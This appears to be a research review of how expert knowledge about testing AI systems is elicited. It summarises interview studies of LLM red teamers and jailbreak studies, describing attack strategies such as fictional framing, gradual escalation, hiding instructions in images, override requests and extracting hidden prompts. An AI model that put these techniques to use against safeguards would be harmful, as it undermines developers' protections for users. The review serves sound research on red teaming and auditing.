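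How much an expert omits also depends on the interviewer. *Expertise in Cognitive Task Analysis Interviews* (Koh, Koedinger and colleagues, 2015) analysed eight interviews that one experienced interviewer held with six experts in biological research. The interviewer constantly paraphrased the answers so the experts could correct them. When an expert used a verb such as "determine" or "decide", the interviewer usually asked about the alternatives or how the expert chose between them. Sometimes the interviewer kept asking for more options, because experts tend to consider only the best ones and unconsciously omit the rest. Koh and colleagues note that the skill of running such an interview is itself largely implicit, so two interviewers may get different accounts from the same expert.

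### Interviewing several experts

Interviewing more experts should fill some of the gaps. Suppose that each expert has a 0.7 probability of omitting any given decision, in line with the 70% claim, and that different experts' omissions are independent. Three experts would then together report about 66% of the decisions (1 − 0.7³), and six would report about 88% (1 − 0.7⁶).

Experts' omissions are unlikely to be independent, because practice probably makes many of the same decisions automatic for all of them. Suppose instead that every expert omits the same 40% of decisions and has a 50% chance of reporting each of the others. One expert still reports 30% of the decisions on average, but additional experts add much less than they would if omissions were independent.

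| Experts interviewed | Coverage if omissions are independent | Coverage if nobody reports 40% of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 6 | 88% | 59% |
| 12 | 99% | 60% |

The 40% figure is hypothetical, but any shared difficulty in reporting certain decisions has this effect. With the shared blind spot, the sixth interview adds only about one percentage point of coverage, so a researcher might conclude that the list is nearly complete when 40% of the decisions are missing. More interviews of the same kind won't reveal them. The researcher would do better to watch the experts work, or to recruit people who learned the job differently.

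### Training based on experts' accounts

Incomplete accounts can still help learners. *Cognitive Task Analysis–Based Training* (Tofel-Grehl and Feldon, 2013) combined studies that compared training based on cognitive task analysis with other instruction. Trainees taught with cognitive task analysis scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee in this group would outperform about 81% of those in the comparison groups.

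This is a large effect for any kind of training, but it varied substantially with the method of analysis and the setting. It also doesn't show that the experts described their own thinking accurately, because a course designer who spends many hours questioning experts may produce clearer and fuller materials for other reasons. The result makes it reasonable to expect that novice AI testers could benefit from experts' accounts, though the benefit could be much larger or smaller.

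### Rules inferred from experts' behaviour

Researchers can also look for patterns in what experts do, without asking them to explain it. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had a language model infer the rules that expert maths tutors follow, then compared these rules with a framework based on interviews with experts.

The framework and the tutoring examples came from an earlier project by Wang and colleagues, who collected 700 real conversations between tutors and children in first to fifth grade. Each excerpt ends with a child's mistake, followed by replies from a novice tutor and an expert. In one, a child said that Mike, who had four cookies and ate three, had ten left. The novice praised the attempt and awarded a point. The expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate. Wang and colleagues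 also interviewed four expert tutors and wrote the framework, which has three steps, each with a list of options: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. One typical result had eight steps, including acknowledging the student's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. GPT-4o also wrote rules without seeing any conversations, and rules based on the conversations but limited to three steps.

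The researchers then tested each set of guidance in two ways. First, GPT-4o used it to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations. Second, people with no experience of maths tutoring read it, studied three examples and replied to five mistakes each. After exclusions, 456 people remained, including a group that saw only the examples. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and also scored its own replies for sounding human.

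| Guidance | GPT-4o's gain over no guidance (points) | Novices' gap to the experts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Framework from expert interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Model's rules, written without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Model's rules from conversations | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| Model's rules from conversations, limited to three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The rules from conversations did best in both tests. Novices who read them scored about as well as the experts and half a point better than novices who read the interview framework. Cho and colleagues conclude that the model had captured knowledge the experts could not put into words.

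The detailed scores make this less convincing. Novices who used the rules the model drew from conversations outscored those who used the interview framework mostly on caring, by 0.82 points. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. Under the model's rules, tutors begin by acknowledging the student's effort and end with encouragement, whereas the framework lists encouragement only among many options. About 60% of the novices who used the model's rules began with something like "Good try". It is obvious without a language model that tutors should be encouraging, and the four experts may not have thought it worth saying.

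Cho and colleagues also gave GPT-4o general tips on correcting students, taken from two university websites. Its replies scored about as well overall as those based on the inferred rules. Replies based on the inferred rules scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher on usefulness, so the rules seem to contain something specific to maths. The researchers then repeated the first test with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rules from conversations were not significantly better than rules the same models wrote without seeing an expert at work, perhaps because the models had already learned most of what the conversations contained. With a weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, the interview framework led to better replies than any of the model's own rules.

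The scoring is reasonably sound. Eight people with tutoring experience rated a sample of the replies, and their ranking agreed well with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.71). Agreement was weaker (0.54) for usefulness, the quality that matters most here.

However, good scores don't show that the rules describe how the experts think. GPT-4o's replies under the inferred rules scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' own, so the rules can't simply have reproduced what the experts do. The study shows that a model can write helpful guidance after reading experts' work. The title's claim that the model can explain the experts would need a different test, such as predicting which strategy a particular expert will choose next.

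The method would be easy to try on AI testers because their chat logs already exist. But a tester has to decide where to look for a mistake, while a tutor responds to one already on the screen. Wang and colleagues' data also paired novice and expert replies to the same mistake, which made the difference in skill easy to see. Researchers could collect similar data on AI testing by stopping a chatbot conversation at the same point for novices and experts and asking each what they would type next.

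### Think-alouds written by a language model

Since expert time is scarce, a researcher might have a language model produce the think-aloud too. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, using 630 remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems. They asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark.

GPT-4.1's remarks were longer and more fluent than the students', and much more closely connected to what came before. When one student had said only "Two atoms", the model continued with an orderly explanation of the whole problem. Giving the model more information about the problem made its remarks slightly more similar to the students', but also even more unnaturally coherent.

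GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students' performance. They got about 36% of the steps right, while the model's average estimate was 69%, or 83% when it had more information. A smaller open model, WizardLM-2, had the same faults.

Borchers and colleagues studied learners. Experts are usually more coherent when they think aloud, so a model might imitate an expert tester more closely. The study also used very simple instructions and did not train the models on real think-alouds. Still, a researcher studying testers needs the hesitations and abandoned ideas, because they show which tests the expert considered and rejected. A model that replaces them with a tidy line of reasoning would produce the kind of plausible account Nisbett and Wilson warned about.

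## Interview studies of red teamers

The 12 strategies and 35 techniques mentioned earlier come from interviews held in the first weeks after ChatGPT came out. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who deliberately provoked language models into abnormal output. The activity was so new that it had no agreed name. Some called it prompt engineering, others gaming or hacking, and one called it spellcasting.

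### Twenty-eight early red teamers

The interviews took place by video call in December 2022 and January 2023. Some participants worked on company red teams. Most attacked models in their own time, largely out of curiosity or for fun, and their jobs included software engineer, game designer, artist and inventory worker at a cannabis farm.

Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build their categories from the interviews instead of testing a hypothesis. The analysis starts with the first interview and shapes the later ones. The original questions didn't include a demonstration, but after the first interview the researchers realised that concrete examples made the conversation much more productive, so they began asking participants to share their screens and attack a model while talking. This made the interviews more like think-aloud sessions, although participants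 answering an interviewer's questions will probably explain their thoughts as well as voice them.

The recordings came to 1,603 minutes, or about 57 minutes per person. Two of the researchers annotated three interviews together, then invited one of those interviewees to join the analysis because they valued his knowledge. The three of them divided up ten more interviews, annotated another two jointly, and agreed on what their labels meant. Inie then annotated the last 13 interviews, nearly half of the total, alone. The team applied 265 labels to more than 2,000 passages and grouped the labels into 16 categories.

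The choice of participants is a bigger concern. The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions of attacks, then asked them to suggest others. Of the 12 people they approached who were not men, only four agreed to take part. Inie and colleagues wonder whether women are less drawn to open-ended tinkering with technology. However, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, found that 28% had deliberately bypassed a chatbot's restrictions, and that men were only slightly more likely to have done so. The interviews probably missed many people who attack chatbots without posting about it.

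The researchers stopped at 28 partly because later interviews added little to their categories. But many participants knew one another and swapped ideas in the same online groups, so they may have shared blind spots. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), which interviewed security professionals, tried to reduce this problem by also recruiting at conferences and inviting people from different branches of security.

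### Five categories of strategy

Inie and colleagues built their list by comparing 190 passages about strategies with 134 about specific tools. Most of the technique names come from the participants, while the researchers named the strategies and sorted them into five categories.

| Category | What the tester does | Strategies | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Changes the form of a request, for example by using code or a more formal style | 3 | 15 |
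| Rhetoric | Uses persuasion, distraction or innocent-sounding questions, as one might with a person | 2 | 5 |
| Possible worlds | Describes an imaginary setting in which different rules apply | 2 | 3 |
| Fictionalizing | Borrows a familiar genre, story or character | 3 | 7 |
| Stratagems | Takes advantage of how chatbots work, for example by requesting the same answer many times | 2 | 5 |

Most of these strategies help a tester who already knows what output to aim for. Several participants described games in which the player tries to get one particular forbidden answer. The shop's refund chatbot already answers questions about refunds, so its tester instead has to find out which answers are wrong. One participant said that much of the difficulty was knowing what to want from a model, and that with an actual goal, "I'm full of ideas."

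One method in the study does help a tester decide where to look. A participant who tested models for bias would list 10 to 20 approaches on one axis of a spreadsheet and identity attributes, such as race, gender, age and body type, on the other, then try to cover every combination. Fifteen approaches and seven attributes make 105 combinations. The finished grid shows whether the model fails more often on, say, gender than on race, and an empty cell marks a combination nobody has tested. In Pirolli and Card's model, the grid is a schema. The refund tester could make a similar grid with ways of asking on one axis and kinds of customer on the other.

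### Choosing the next attempt

The catalogue doesn't cover when to use each technique. Participants decided this quickly, and often without a plan. One said much of the skill was to "make snap judgments about what techniques will work". Another described spending an hour or two in a kind of trance of trial and error, sometimes over a question that had just come to mind.

Inie and colleagues compare this to what the philosopher Donald Schön called reflection-in-action, in which a practitioner works out how to handle an unfamiliar case by trying things and observing the results. Most of the hobbyists spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Attacks had no natural end point, so the hobbyists stopped when the output seemed good enough.

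Sometimes the best next step was to start over, because a chatbot's reply depends on the whole conversation so far and one unhelpful turn can affect everything after it. One participant said that once a model had put werewolves in a story, the only remedy was to go back to a point before they appeared.

NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, a company article about the same study, comes closer to stating a rule. When red teamers sense that a model is about to refuse, they may back off or open a new chat with a slightly different approach, but if it seems about to comply, they may keep pushing with small variations. A novice would need to know how to tell these situations apart, and the article doesn't identify the cue. It might be a hedge in the model's wording or a change in its tone. An interviewer using the critical decision method would ask what the red teamer had noticed.

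Participants also had to judge whether an attack had worked. If a tester tries to make a chatbot reveal its developer's hidden instructions, the chatbot's answer may be made up. A few participants therefore gave a model instructions they had written themselves, so they could compare its answer with the real text. A novice could easily copy this method because it doesn't depend on intuition.

### The alchemist mindset

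Inie and colleagues define red teaming by five characteristics: red teamers look for a system's limits, mean no harm, work by hand, build on one another's efforts, and have an "alchemist mindset". This mindset means mixing things together to see what happens, without claiming to know why it works. One participant said red teamers had something more like a "pile of powders and potions" than a "toolbox", because people know what a tool does before they pick it up.

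The same participant thought this attitude stopped people from believing too firmly in their own ideas about the models. That seems wise, because people readily invent plausible explanations. But a tester who never forms a hypothesis will learn little from a failed attempt.

Some participants were much more methodical than alchemists. One wrote instructions as if for a diligent person with a high-school education who couldn't ask questions, then looked for problems in the output and worked backwards to fix each one. Inie and colleagues mostly avoid giving numbers, so it is hard to tell how common this was. They argue that their purpose was to map the ways people red team, and that a method should be included even if only one person used it. This is reasonable for a first study, but it leaves open which methods red teamers use most and which work best.

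### Borrowed ideas and missing records

Red teamers got many of their ideas from one another. One participant estimated that the scene had at most a dozen active people on Twitter, who took up each other's ideas in group chats as in improvised comedy. Professionals also borrowed ideas. A member of one company's red team said they had started with an academic framework, but for later systems they went "back to square one" and built a set of tools as Twitter users were doing.

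Most participants had no system for storing their prompts or results, and many felt they should have one. They relied on memory and scattered notes, and the community shared its discoveries as screenshots. One participant did score models in a spreadsheet.

Without logs, researchers have a harder time checking participants' accounts of their past work. Failed attempts are especially likely to be lost, since people have little reason to share a screenshot of a refusal. Yet novices would benefit from knowing what experts tried without success.

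### How long techniques last

Attacks stopped working from week to week during the interview period. One participant thought that the original form of prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the developer's instructions, might have lasted only from early to late 2022. Inie and colleagues conclude that techniques often go out of date sooner than strategies. The same participant expected attacks that exploit uncertainty about what is appropriate to outlive blunt commands to ignore the rules. This is plausible because it is easier to train a model to reject a particular command than to judge every piece of fiction correctly.

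The participants discussed models that have long been superseded, including GPT-3 and the first version of ChatGPT. By the time Inie and colleagues published the study in *PLOS ONE* in January 2025, many of the techniques they had seen no longer worked on the most popular models.

The evidence that strategies last longer is weaker. Inie and colleagues point out that later lists by other researchers contain mostly the same categories. This shows that people kept describing attacks in similar terms, not that the attacks kept working. A category as broad as "persuasion" will also survive almost any change in the models, because it includes so little detail about what to do.

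### How far people without expertise succeed

Inie and colleagues did not measure their participants' skill. They chose people who were prominent online, and prominence may reflect a talent for writing funny posts. One professional could not recall their team ever failing, and if models were that easy to break, success would not have distinguished experts from non-experts either.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, compared people with different levels of experience. They recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT and asked them to rate their knowledge of jailbreaking (getting round a model's restrictions) from 1 to 10. The 46 who gave themselves 5 or less counted as novices, and the other 46 as experts. Everyone was asked to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, and could make as many or as few attempts as they liked. Half of each group could also use ChatGPT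 to help write prompts.

The detailed results show that experience made a difference, although the paper's abstract reports that users often succeeded regardless of expertise. Experts more often obtained the most detailed answers and tended to succeed more times, while some novices failed at every attempt. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the fake story, compared with 11 experts, and this never worked. About half of the novices then made small changes to the request, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, which also failed.

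Much of the experts' advantage may have come from knowing what others had already tried. Most experts imitated existing jailbreaks, often using the same keywords. The novices' prompts were more varied, and some novices came up with a new type of excuse that worked at least once for everyone who tried it. This suggests a team looking for new kinds of failure should include some beginners.

Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference, but with only 46 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The comparison between novices and experts also has problems, because people rated their own expertise and those who rated themselves highly may have been keener and made more attempts. The task gave everyone a target, so the study did not measure whether experts are better at finding a failure that nobody has specified.

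After the session, participants suggested two more strategies, which the researchers tried briefly. One was to move gradually from a harmless request to the harmful one, and it failed halfway. But a participant in Inie and colleagues' study described getting results this way, and Microsoft's red team reports that one version of it is highly effective against a wide range of models. A strategy's name is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work. The result also depends on the model, the goal and how well the tester carries it out, and a catalogue of strategies leaves these out.

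### Lessons from Microsoft's red team

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives a better answer to where to start. It describes eight lessons from more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team carried out between 2021 and October 2024.

Their first lesson is to start with the harm a system could cause and work backwards to how it could happen. They recommend asking what the system can do and where people will use it. For example, the same model poses more risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write fiction. A model's abilities can also rule out some tests. If a small model can't read encoded text, there is no point in encoding a request. The catalogue of techniques lacks this kind of advice about when to use a technique.

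The team also found that simple methods often work as well as mathematically optimised attacks, and sometimes better. One reason is that a product contains more than a model. In one operation, the model usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the testers put the instructions in an image. A tester who only reworded the text might have concluded that the model was safe.

Bullwinkel and colleagues test systems as ordinary users as well as attackers, and they argue that a harmful answer is probably worse when someone gets it by accident. To look for gender bias in an image generator, they described scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss without giving either person's gender. They sent each description 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Repeating the description can reveal a pattern, which a single picture of a female secretary can't do.

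The team uses its own software, PyRIT, to run attacks and score answers on a large scale. This lets the team cover more risks, but it still relies on people to set priorities, recognise new kinds of harm and judge answers in specialised fields such as medicine.

This is a company's account of its own work. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not compare teams that followed the lessons with teams that didn't, or report how many failures each approach found. Their advice about harms and capabilities is sensible and draws on far more products than a typical interviewee could have tested. Their claim that human judgement is crucial deserves more caution, because their job is to provide that judgement and they were writing before the current generation of models.

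### People who build test datasets

Many developers test their models with prompt datasets that other people built, so those people influence what later tests look for. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners for 40 to 60 minutes each. Twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students.

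The researchers considered observing people at work, which might have revealed more tacit knowledge. They chose interviews because red teaming projects are often confidential and observation would not show why people made their choices. To keep participants from describing an idealised process, they read each person's papers and datasets beforehand and asked about specific decisions. This is a good precaution, but the reasons people gave could still be wrong.

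Twenty of the 22 participants thought of red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts. They wanted coverage and diversity as well as a high attack success rate. The other two thought of it as detecting a known type of bad content, such as hate speech. Participants tended to see red teaming in terms of the field they had trained in.

Nineteen participants worked with single-turn prompts, in which the tester sends one message and judges one reply. Such tests miss any failure that develops over a conversation, including those that red teamers find by adjusting to each answer.

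Participants who reused a dataset usually also adopted its definition of harm. One found that a popular collection of more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same actions in different words. Another considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published list of risks, but it is representative only if the list is complete. Participants who built their own datasets also made personal choices. One team that built a dataset about social stigmas kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the United States.

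Two participants collected real conversations but chose their categories at different stages. One fixed 22 categories in advance, which made the test systematic but could hide a kind of harm that nobody had expected. The other read the conversations first and then grouped them into six types of risk, which allowed for unexpected risks but depended more on the researcher's judgement.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that the practitioners tended to overlook where people would use a model and who might be harmed. None of the practitioners had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. The sample is narrow, since the researchers chose whom to invite by their datasets' downloads, citations and similar signs of popularity, and only three people from industry took part. But other testers are most likely to inherit the gaps in popular datasets.

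### Limits that organisations set

Employers also narrow the search. For *Organization Matters*, Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li interviewed 17 people who did red teaming or related work at technology companies, universities and government projects in China. Only two were women. More than half had less than a year's experience, so the interviewees were not necessarily experts.

Some of the red teamers interviewed had very little say in what they tested. One worked on a chatbot that comments on social media posts. The four team members each monitored a different set of keywords, and they discussed nothing outside the list. Another tested a government chatbot against four or five thousand sensitive terms compiled by agencies and monitoring firms. A list like this makes it easy to show that testing is complete, but a harmful answer that contains none of the terms will pass.

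Other testers found problems that their managers did not want them to find. Most red teaming started after developers had built the product, when a serious flaw would be expensive to fix. On the fifth day of one exercise, a boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team (the system's defenders) win. In another project, testers got into a weather-prediction system and paused its connected sensors. Their leaders were furious and told them to stop. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant firm on AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst.

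Knowing the developers well could also limit the search. One participant said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs along the same lines, and so try attacks the model is already defended against. A manager elsewhere told testers to use their imagination and avoid any strategy already described online, assuming the engineers would have fixed it. This encourages new ideas, but testers who follow it don't check whether the known strategies still work.

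These accounts come from the testers, and the keyword lists partly reflect Chinese regulation. Still, testers outside China probably face the same pressure to find fewer problems just before a launch. That pressure also complicates any attempt to record expertise. A researcher who watched the social media tester at work would mostly learn what was on the keyword list. To see the tester's own judgement, the researcher would have to remove the list and ask where the tester would look next.

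## Think-aloud and diary studies of people auditing algorithms

In late 2020, DeVos and colleagues asked 23 everyday internet users, aged 20 to 64, to find harmful bias in Google Images, and watched them search without a list to follow. Because the participants were not professional auditors, the study shows where ideas for tests can come from but not how a specialist would choose among them.

### Searching Google Images

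Each think-aloud session lasted about an hour. Participants first searched for five things that the researchers expected to produce biased results: a librarian, a thug, one person nagging another, a beautiful woman and a wedding. The wedding results mostly showed Western ceremonies. Participants then made up their own searches, and the interviewers asked why they had chosen them. Because they were asked to explain their choices, participants may have reconstructed some of their reasons afterward.

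The first five searches influenced what some participants tried next. After "thug", for example, they tried "criminal" and "police". But many ideas came from participants' own lives. A computer science student expected a search for computer scientists to show a lot of men. Another participant had talked with their partner, who played video games, about how male that world is, and searched for "gamer". Another searched for a maid because of *The Help*, a film in which Black women work as maids. When the researchers asked for a picture of a wedding, a participant who hoped to marry a woman and was tired of seeing straight weddings typed "lesbian wedding".

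Experience also affected what people saw in the results. A plus-size participant noticed that pictures of a "group of people" lacked larger bodies. An Indian participant saw that the wedding pictures were wrong for India. When describing how they had come across bias, 17 of the 23 participants referred to their own background, people they knew or the media.

For the next part of the study, participants kept a diary for 14 days. Whenever they found something that might be harmful, they sent a screenshot and explained how they had found it and whom it might hurt. Twenty-two people sent 160 reports, of which 86 came from deliberate searching and 74 from ordinary use of websites and apps. One participant noticed a pattern that people probably wouldn't think to search for. Facebook suggested the reaction "beautiful" only for stories that showed a woman, a feminine figure or a pet.

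Some of the 160 reports may not describe real failures, because the researchers encouraged people to report cases they were unsure about and paid $5 per report, up to $30. Only 77 reports described a problem as both algorithmic and harmful.

### Search inspiration, sensemaking and remediation

From the sessions and diaries, DeVos and colleagues built a model with three stages, which people can go through in any order. In search inspiration, people get an idea of where to look, either by noticing a pattern or by remembering bias they have seen before. In sensemaking, they work out whether the results are biased and whether the bias is harmful. In remediation, they try to avoid or counter the problem, for example by rewording the search, warning friends or putting pressure on the company.

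One participant typed "nagging" and noticed that Google kept suggesting "wife", an example of search inspiration. Others tried to make sense of the nagging pictures by searching for "nagging man" and "man nagging", but still got no pictures of men nagging. Remediation can start the process again. For example, a person who types "Indian wedding" to get better pictures also learns something about what Google shows for "wedding" alone.

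The model suggests that people often start from a bias they already know from the world outside the algorithm, whereas Pirolli and Card's model did not specify what an investigator tries first.

Fourteen participants used comparison to make sense of what they found. One searched for "good neighborhood" and then "bad neighborhood" and compared the people and places in the pictures. A novice could copy this strategy without sharing the participant's background.

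The participants' judgements were less reliable than their ideas. After searching for "beautiful woman", one person thought every race was represented and another saw nobody with a different skin tone. People sometimes took one or two pictures of a minority as evidence that the results were diverse, and sometimes as evidence that they were biased. Seven participants reasoned circularly, thinking that search results should match reality but using the results to decide what reality was like. One of them saw mostly women and concluded that women must dominate the field.

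DeVos and colleagues also saw signs of confirmation bias. Some people searched for a term because they expected a certain bias, found little or no evidence of it, and still concluded they had been right. Others changed their minds, including one who expected pictures of cooking to show mainly women but decided the results were fine. People's experience helps them decide where to look, but it can evidently also make them too sure of what they have found.

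### How groups corrected and extended individual findings

In February 2021, DeVos and colleagues held four workshops with three to five participants each. The groups read anonymous reports from the diary study, picked one and wrote a fuller version together. The researchers had included a few weak reports to see how participants would handle them.

The groups were good at thinking of other explanations for apparent bias. According to one diary report, a search for "pretty ear piercings" returned only white women. A workshop participant suspected that the pictures came from a company's advertisement rather than the search itself. According to another report, YouTube kept recommending videos by and for men to someone learning game design. The group wanted to know the person's age, gender and search history, and whether they had used a private browsing window. The answers would help separate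 a general bias from recommendations based on what that person had watched.

Groups also added experiences missing from the original report. One diary writer had complained that pictures of disability mostly showed wheelchairs and canes. A participant with an autistic child in the family described searching online for the child's symptoms and explained how a narrow portrayal of disability could mislead a family in that position.

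However, the groups often failed to settle on a cause because they could not question the person who had made the report. One group thought about missing information only because the report form included a question about it. A form with the right questions is easy to write down and reuse, and it seems to have partly substituted for an auditor's experience.

Outside the laboratory, users can test their explanations as well as discuss them. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) defines its title term as users detecting and investigating harmful behaviour in systems they use day to day. The paper collects 15 cases and examines four closely, including the tests of Twitter's image cropping.

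In one of those tests, a user put the white politician Mitch McConnell at one end of a long picture and Barack Obama at the other. Twitter's preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the reason, so the user swapped it with Obama's blue one, and the preview still showed McConnell. Other users varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, and some tried cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineer joined in to explain that the algorithm didn't use facial recognition.

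This is close to a controlled experiment, in which researchers change one thing at a time. No single user had to think of every explanation or doubt their own, because other users readily did both. Twitter had tested the algorithm for bias before release and missed the problem.

Even a large group of users can fail to prove that an algorithm is biased. From 2011, many business owners suspected that Yelp, a review site, hid good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They compared notes on Yelp's own forum, and complaints led to almost 700 lawsuits, but nobody proved the bias. Guests on Booking.com had no forum and worked mostly alone, but they found that a hotel given the lowest mark in every category still scored 2.5 out of 10. Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1.

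The difference is probably due to how easy the tests were. A guest could enter the lowest marks and read the score, but a business owner could not see how Yelp would have treated the same reviews if the business had bought advertising. Shen and colleagues found their cases through news and social media, so they probably missed many audits that attracted no attention.

### Who does the work in a user audit

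*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) studied 17,984 tweets from four cases. The cases were Twitter's image cropping; ImageNet Roulette, an art project that exposed the offensive labels an image classifier gave to people; Portrait AI, an app that redrew people of colour as white; and the Apple Card, which users accused of giving women lower credit limits than men. The researchers sorted the tweets by whether they contributed a hypothesis, evidence, publicity, context or an emotional reaction.

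| Case | Tweets | Hypotheses | Evidence | Most common contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter cropping | 11,323 | 5.7% | 9.7% | Emotional reaction (69%) |
| ImageNet Roulette | 2,813 | 0.1% | 52.4% | Evidence |
| Portrait AI | 1,440 | 0.5% | 72.5% | Evidence |
| Apple Card | 2,408 | 0.3% | 3.7% | Publicity (85%) |

Very few tweets explained the algorithm's behaviour. In the cropping case, 10,160 people took part, but only about 6% posted more than once. Seven of the ten most prolific posters had a research or technical background. The typical participant therefore did little investigating, but such participants helped create the publicity that pushed Twitter to act.

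The percentages are approximate because Li and colleagues labelled 1,800 tweets by hand and trained software to label the rest, with 88% accuracy. A share as small as 0.1% therefore means little. The software used only the text of the tweets, not the pictures. Much of the "evidence" about Portrait AI came from people who just wanted to share their portraits.

Discussion was also badly scattered. The cropping tweets belonged to 883 separate conversations, so a person in one could easily repeat a test that someone in another had already run. A suspicion can also get wide publicity without being correct. New York's financial regulator investigated the Apple Card and found no illegal discrimination against women.

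### Red teaming by people who face the stereotype

Some researchers recruit people who have experienced a particular bias and ask them to provoke it in AI systems. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 people who had attended universities outside Seoul. South Koreans often look down on these universities and call them *jibangdae*, a derogatory label that can count against graduates in hiring and even in dating.

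After a short training session, each person spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini express the stereotype. They could use templates for several general kinds of attack. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

The participants often objected to replies that contained no insult. They most often marked an unstated assumption that graduates of regional universities are inferior or that graduates of Seoul universities are superior, which accounted for 35 of the 139 instances of harmful behaviour. One reply said that students at top Seoul universities often seem like "successful seniors" to high school pupils, which an outsider could read as a harmless remark about prestige. Participants also objected when a chatbot treated discrimination as inevitable and advised people to overcome it through their own effort.

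Participants also drew on their experience to design attacks. A private tutor had heard from older colleagues that parents in one area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. The tutor wondered what such parents said in private and built a role-play around it. Participants used their own discomfort to decide what to ask next. If a reply brought back the feeling of a real humiliation, they pressed further on that point. A researcher could record this as a heuristic, but it would be of little use to a tester who doesn't feel the discomfort.

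The study had no comparison group of Seoul graduates, so it can't show that outsiders would have missed these problems. Participants who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.49), but they judged their own results. People who see more harm in a reply will count more successes even if they are no better at provoking harmful replies.

Participants' distress ratings rose by 1.08 standard deviations during the session, a large effect, and their negative emotions rose almost as much. They became more conscious of the stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, though their opinion of themselves as individuals hardly changed. Five people reacted so strongly that the researchers recommended follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's discriminatory statements instead of disputing them. Another felt that "the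 whole world" was speaking through the chatbot.

Failed attempts could also upset participants. One who never succeeded felt ashamed of having tried so hard to make a chatbot call people like them inferior. But several participants were proud of their successes, and 14 of the 20 said the session was too short.

Kim and colleagues measured the effects right after the task, so it is unclear how long they lasted. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the harm of reading insults about oneself from the harm of reading insults in general. The researchers had also turned away seven applicants who seemed at risk of reliving a trauma, so an employer that did no screening might see worse effects.

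### Whether lived experience can be written down

A written guide can pass on ideas for tests, just as a film can. It may not be enough to pass on the skill of finding these failures if that skill comes from a person's life, but several of DeVos and colleagues' participants got their ideas second-hand. The participant who searched for a maid got the idea from a film, and the one who searched for "gamer" got it from conversations with a partner. Collins calls such knowledge relational, meaning that people could share it if someone thought to ask.

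In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), more than 100 people with disabilities took part in workshops about how language models fail them. The researchers then worked with a smaller group of disabled contributors and red teamers to turn the results into 12 categories of harm, four recurring patterns of attack and 175 prompts. One prompt asks how a blind person can cook an egg, a harmless question that can still get a dangerous reply, such as advice to touch the hot pan. A sighted tester might never have thought of this question but could easily reuse it.

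Judging the replies was much harder to standardise. Two of four annotators, who had experience of different disabilities, judged each of 525 replies, and the pairs disagreed on 27%. Agreement averaged 0.31 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, but only 0.09 for replies that might express pity or glorify disability. Each annotator gave the highest ratings to the kinds of harm closest to their own disability. Anyone writing a definition of pity would have to adopt somebody's view, and hiring one person with a disability would not solve the problem.

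In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested how far written instructions can direct a search. They told 225 red teamers which rule the model should break, which demographic group to target and how aggressive to be. The resulting conversations were less clustered by topic than those from two earlier red-teaming exercises, and their most common themes, gender stereotypes and racial bias, reflected the instructions. Annotators from the targeted group were more sensitive to harm than outsiders, so it still mattered who judged the conversations.

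The instructions told the red teamers which group and which kind of harm to look for. In DeVos and colleagues' study, people's own experience helped them decide this. Written instructions can therefore help a search cover the intended groups and harms, but someone still has to know which ones to list.

The case for involving a person is strongest when the harm is subtle or nobody has described it yet. A list of known harms contains only what its contributors have encountered or imagined, and almost half of the diary reports came from things people noticed by chance. It seems possible to write down many of people's ideas about where to look, but much less of their judgement about what counts as harm.

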